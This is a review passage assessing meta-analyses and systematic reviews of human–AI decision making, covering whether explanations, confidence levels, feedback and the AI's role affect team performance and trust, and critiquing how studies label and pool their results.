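Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only papers that reported how well the human alone, the AI alone and the two together performed.

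On average, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It did better than the human alone, with a g of +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). The +0.64 may be too high, because the researchers found signs that experiments showing this benefit were more likely to be published.

Explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference to the comparison with the better of the two:

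| What participants saw | Effects | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| Confidence level | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence level | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that explanations and confidence levels do not affect how well people and AI work together, and suggest that researchers give these features less attention. The conclusion about their effect is too strong, because the intervals are wide enough to include a modest benefit, particularly from confidence levels. The analysis also records only whether there was an explanation, not which type, so the effects of helpful and harmful types could cancel out.

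Whether the human or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. The human–AI combination beat both when the human was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the pooled papers, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, found this pattern across two tasks that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

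The results varied far more than chance would produce. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two, so the average of −0.23 is a poor predictor of the result for any particular system.

### Explanations with and without feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

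Human–AI teams given explanations but no feedback performed clearly worse than the better of the human and the AI alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the average effect was +0.30, but it came from only 24 effects and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This pattern plausibly arises because people need feedback to learn which of a system's reasons to believe. If the commander sees only the robot's proposals and finds out after each search whether anyone was there, she learns how often the robot is right. If she also sees its reasons, she can learn that it tends to be wrong when it cites heat in a basement. Mental-model theory also predicts this.

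The evidence is only correlational, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, since none of the experiments varied only feedback. Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which gave feedback after every answer, is a reason to interpret the +0.30 cautiously. Its teams did better than either the human or the AI alone, with or without explanations, so an experiment can count as a success for explanations with feedback even though the explanations contributed nothing. Berger and colleagues also say they took the coding of explanations from the original meta-analysis, yet they count 172 effects with explanations, while the original table has 142, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

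### Compared with what?

An explanation nearly always comes with a recommendation, so if people do better with both than with no AI at all, the recommendation alone may account for the improvement. Alufaisan and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that the AI's predictions generally made people more accurate, but the evidence for a further benefit from explanations was inconclusive. They point out that without a group that saw only the predictions, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

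Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone, 77% with a recommendation, and 78% with a recommendation and an explanation. One study compares the last group with people working alone and reports a gain of 8 percentage points. Another compares it with people who saw only the recommendation and reports a gain of 1 percentage point. Both results are correct, but only the second isolates the effect of the explanation, because the first also includes the effect of the recommendation.

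Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled experiments on classification tasks and concluded that people did better with explainable AI, but that the explanations were "not the decisive driver". A later journal version, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that people performed better with explainable AI than with no support, but only slightly better than with the same kind of support without explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias also reported larger gains, so even this small gain may be partly an artefact.

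Haag's meta-analysis is the most relevant for choosing between explanation types because it was designed to compare feature attributions (a form of why explanation), counterfactuals and examples. Haag found no significant difference in performance between them. This agrees with Silva and colleagues' experiment, which is stronger evidence because they gave every participant the same questions. In a meta-analysis, the experiments on counterfactuals may concern loans and those on examples may concern photographs, so differences between tasks can hide a real difference between types. Haag's comparison also leaves out confidence levels and what-if explanations.

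The kind of data may matter more than the type of explanation. *Explain To Decide*, a 2023 review of AI-assisted decision making, describes an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues that found explainable AI more effective with text than with tabular data. The meta-analysis covered 44 studies from only 9 papers.

### Trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI is and how much people trust it. Squaring this correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in trust is associated with explainability. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in the abstract and weak in the main text, and "weak" is correct on the scale they use.

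It is unclear whether explanations cause even this much trust. Atf and Lewis write that explainability does "bolster trust", but a correlation can also arise because people who already like a system rate everything about it more highly. Silva and colleagues found such a correlation even though the format of the explanation made no significant difference to trust. Some of Atf and Lewis's 90 studies concerned data governance or ethics, and one third of the 90 measured trust through interviews and observation, which are hard to turn into a correlation. Their meta-analysis gives no separate figures for different types of explanation.

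Atf and Lewis's definition of trust also covers both trust that a designer produces by showing selected information and trust that people form after seeing everything relevant. A study in which an explanation lowered trust by exposing a poor system would pull the average down, even though the explanation had worked.

A systematic review collects studies by a fixed procedure but does not always combine their results statistically. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed 33 papers from January 2023 to June 2025. Twenty of them dealt with explainability, with mixed results for trust. In several, explanations raised trust and reliance, particularly heat maps in difficult visual tasks. In others, trust did not improve. Some explanations slowed people down, and some added to their cognitive load, especially when people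 saw several types at once.

Abramson and colleagues cite the same two papers as evidence that heat maps brought benefits and that they added load and slowed work. A designer who read only the trust results of those papers would miss these drawbacks.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how researchers define and measure trust. Twelve of the 33 papers gave no definition, and the other 21 took theirs from nine different sources. Twenty-four measured only self-reported trust, not behavior. Only seven papers used the most common questionnaire. Two studies that both report "no effect on trust" can therefore have measured rather different things.

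Only three of the papers in Abramson and colleagues' review studied how an AI expresses confidence. From these, they conclude that people rely on the AI more appropriately when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and that a mismatch leads to overreliance or loss of trust. None of the three compared expressing confidence as a number with using a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…".

### When the labels don't match

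Reviewers comparing explanation types must decide which type each display belongs to, but researchers do not name the types consistently. Silva and colleagues included a probability, such as "80% sure", among their seven explanation formats. Bansal and colleagues' experiment made it part of the baseline to which they added explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues coded it as a feature separate from explanations.

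The word "counterfactual" causes a similar problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) uses it for evidence against the AI's recommendation, such as a note that site B has more victims when the robot has proposed site A. A counterfactual in the usual sense would describe a changed case in which the robot would choose B, which this note does not do. Evidence against the proposal gives the commander a reason to doubt it, while a changed case tells her what the choice depends on, so there is no reason to expect the two to have the same effect.

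Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed 37 studies of AI support for data analysis and found contradictory results on nearly every question. In some studies, counterfactuals increased trust and led people to spend longer on the recommendation, but in others they only added to the mental workload. Some studies found that model cards, which describe an AI's training data and known biases, made people less likely to follow the AI blindly, while others found no effect. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute these contradictions to poor descriptions of the tasks and too little testing with the intended users. They want researchers to report how much participants know about the subject, data analysis and AI. That would help, but a reviewer would still need to see the exact display and baseline.

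### Pooling across roles

These reviews mostly cover AI that advises a person. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only 4 of the 370 effects came from experiments that divided the work between human and AI in advance. In one of these, by Hemmer and colleagues, the AI handled the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people handled the rest. The team reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The four effects averaged g = 0.22, but with so few results the interval was wide (−0.42 to 0.87).

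Abramson and colleagues found just one study of an autonomous system, a drone. None of these reviews reports a pooled effect of agent transparency on operators' performance. The mission experiments would be awkward to combine because they measured outcomes as different as hits on missiles, time to build a house and victims rescued in the right order.

Experiments that vary both the type of explanation and the AI's role would avoid some of these problems, but they are rare. Verhagen's office fire experiment came close to this design, comparing three kinds of message and two levels of autonomy, but both agents had the same role. Without such experiments, a reviewer who finds that giving reasons helps when the AI is an adviser and hinders when it is a teammate cannot tell whether the role, the task or the time pressure caused the difference.

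Even studies that claim to be about teams may have little in common. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers into five kinds of team by features such as how much members depend on each other, who leads and how they communicate. They doubt that findings carry over from one kind to another. They excluded more than a hundred other papers that used "human-AI teaming" only to mean the performance of a system with people in it and gave no further details of the arrangement.

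Hughes and Habli contrast two studies whose results should not be averaged. In one, a person and an AI use face recognition to decide who may enter a restricted building. In the other, two people and an AI take reconnaissance photographs during a flight. At the entrance, a "why" explanation might point to a facial feature that the guard can check before opening the door. During the flight, the crew might still be reading the explanation when they pass the target. If explanations raised performance by 0.4 in the first study and lowered it by 0.4 in the second, the pooled effect would be zero. A designer who concluded that explanations make no difference would leave a useful one out of the entrance system and might add a harmful one to the aircraft.
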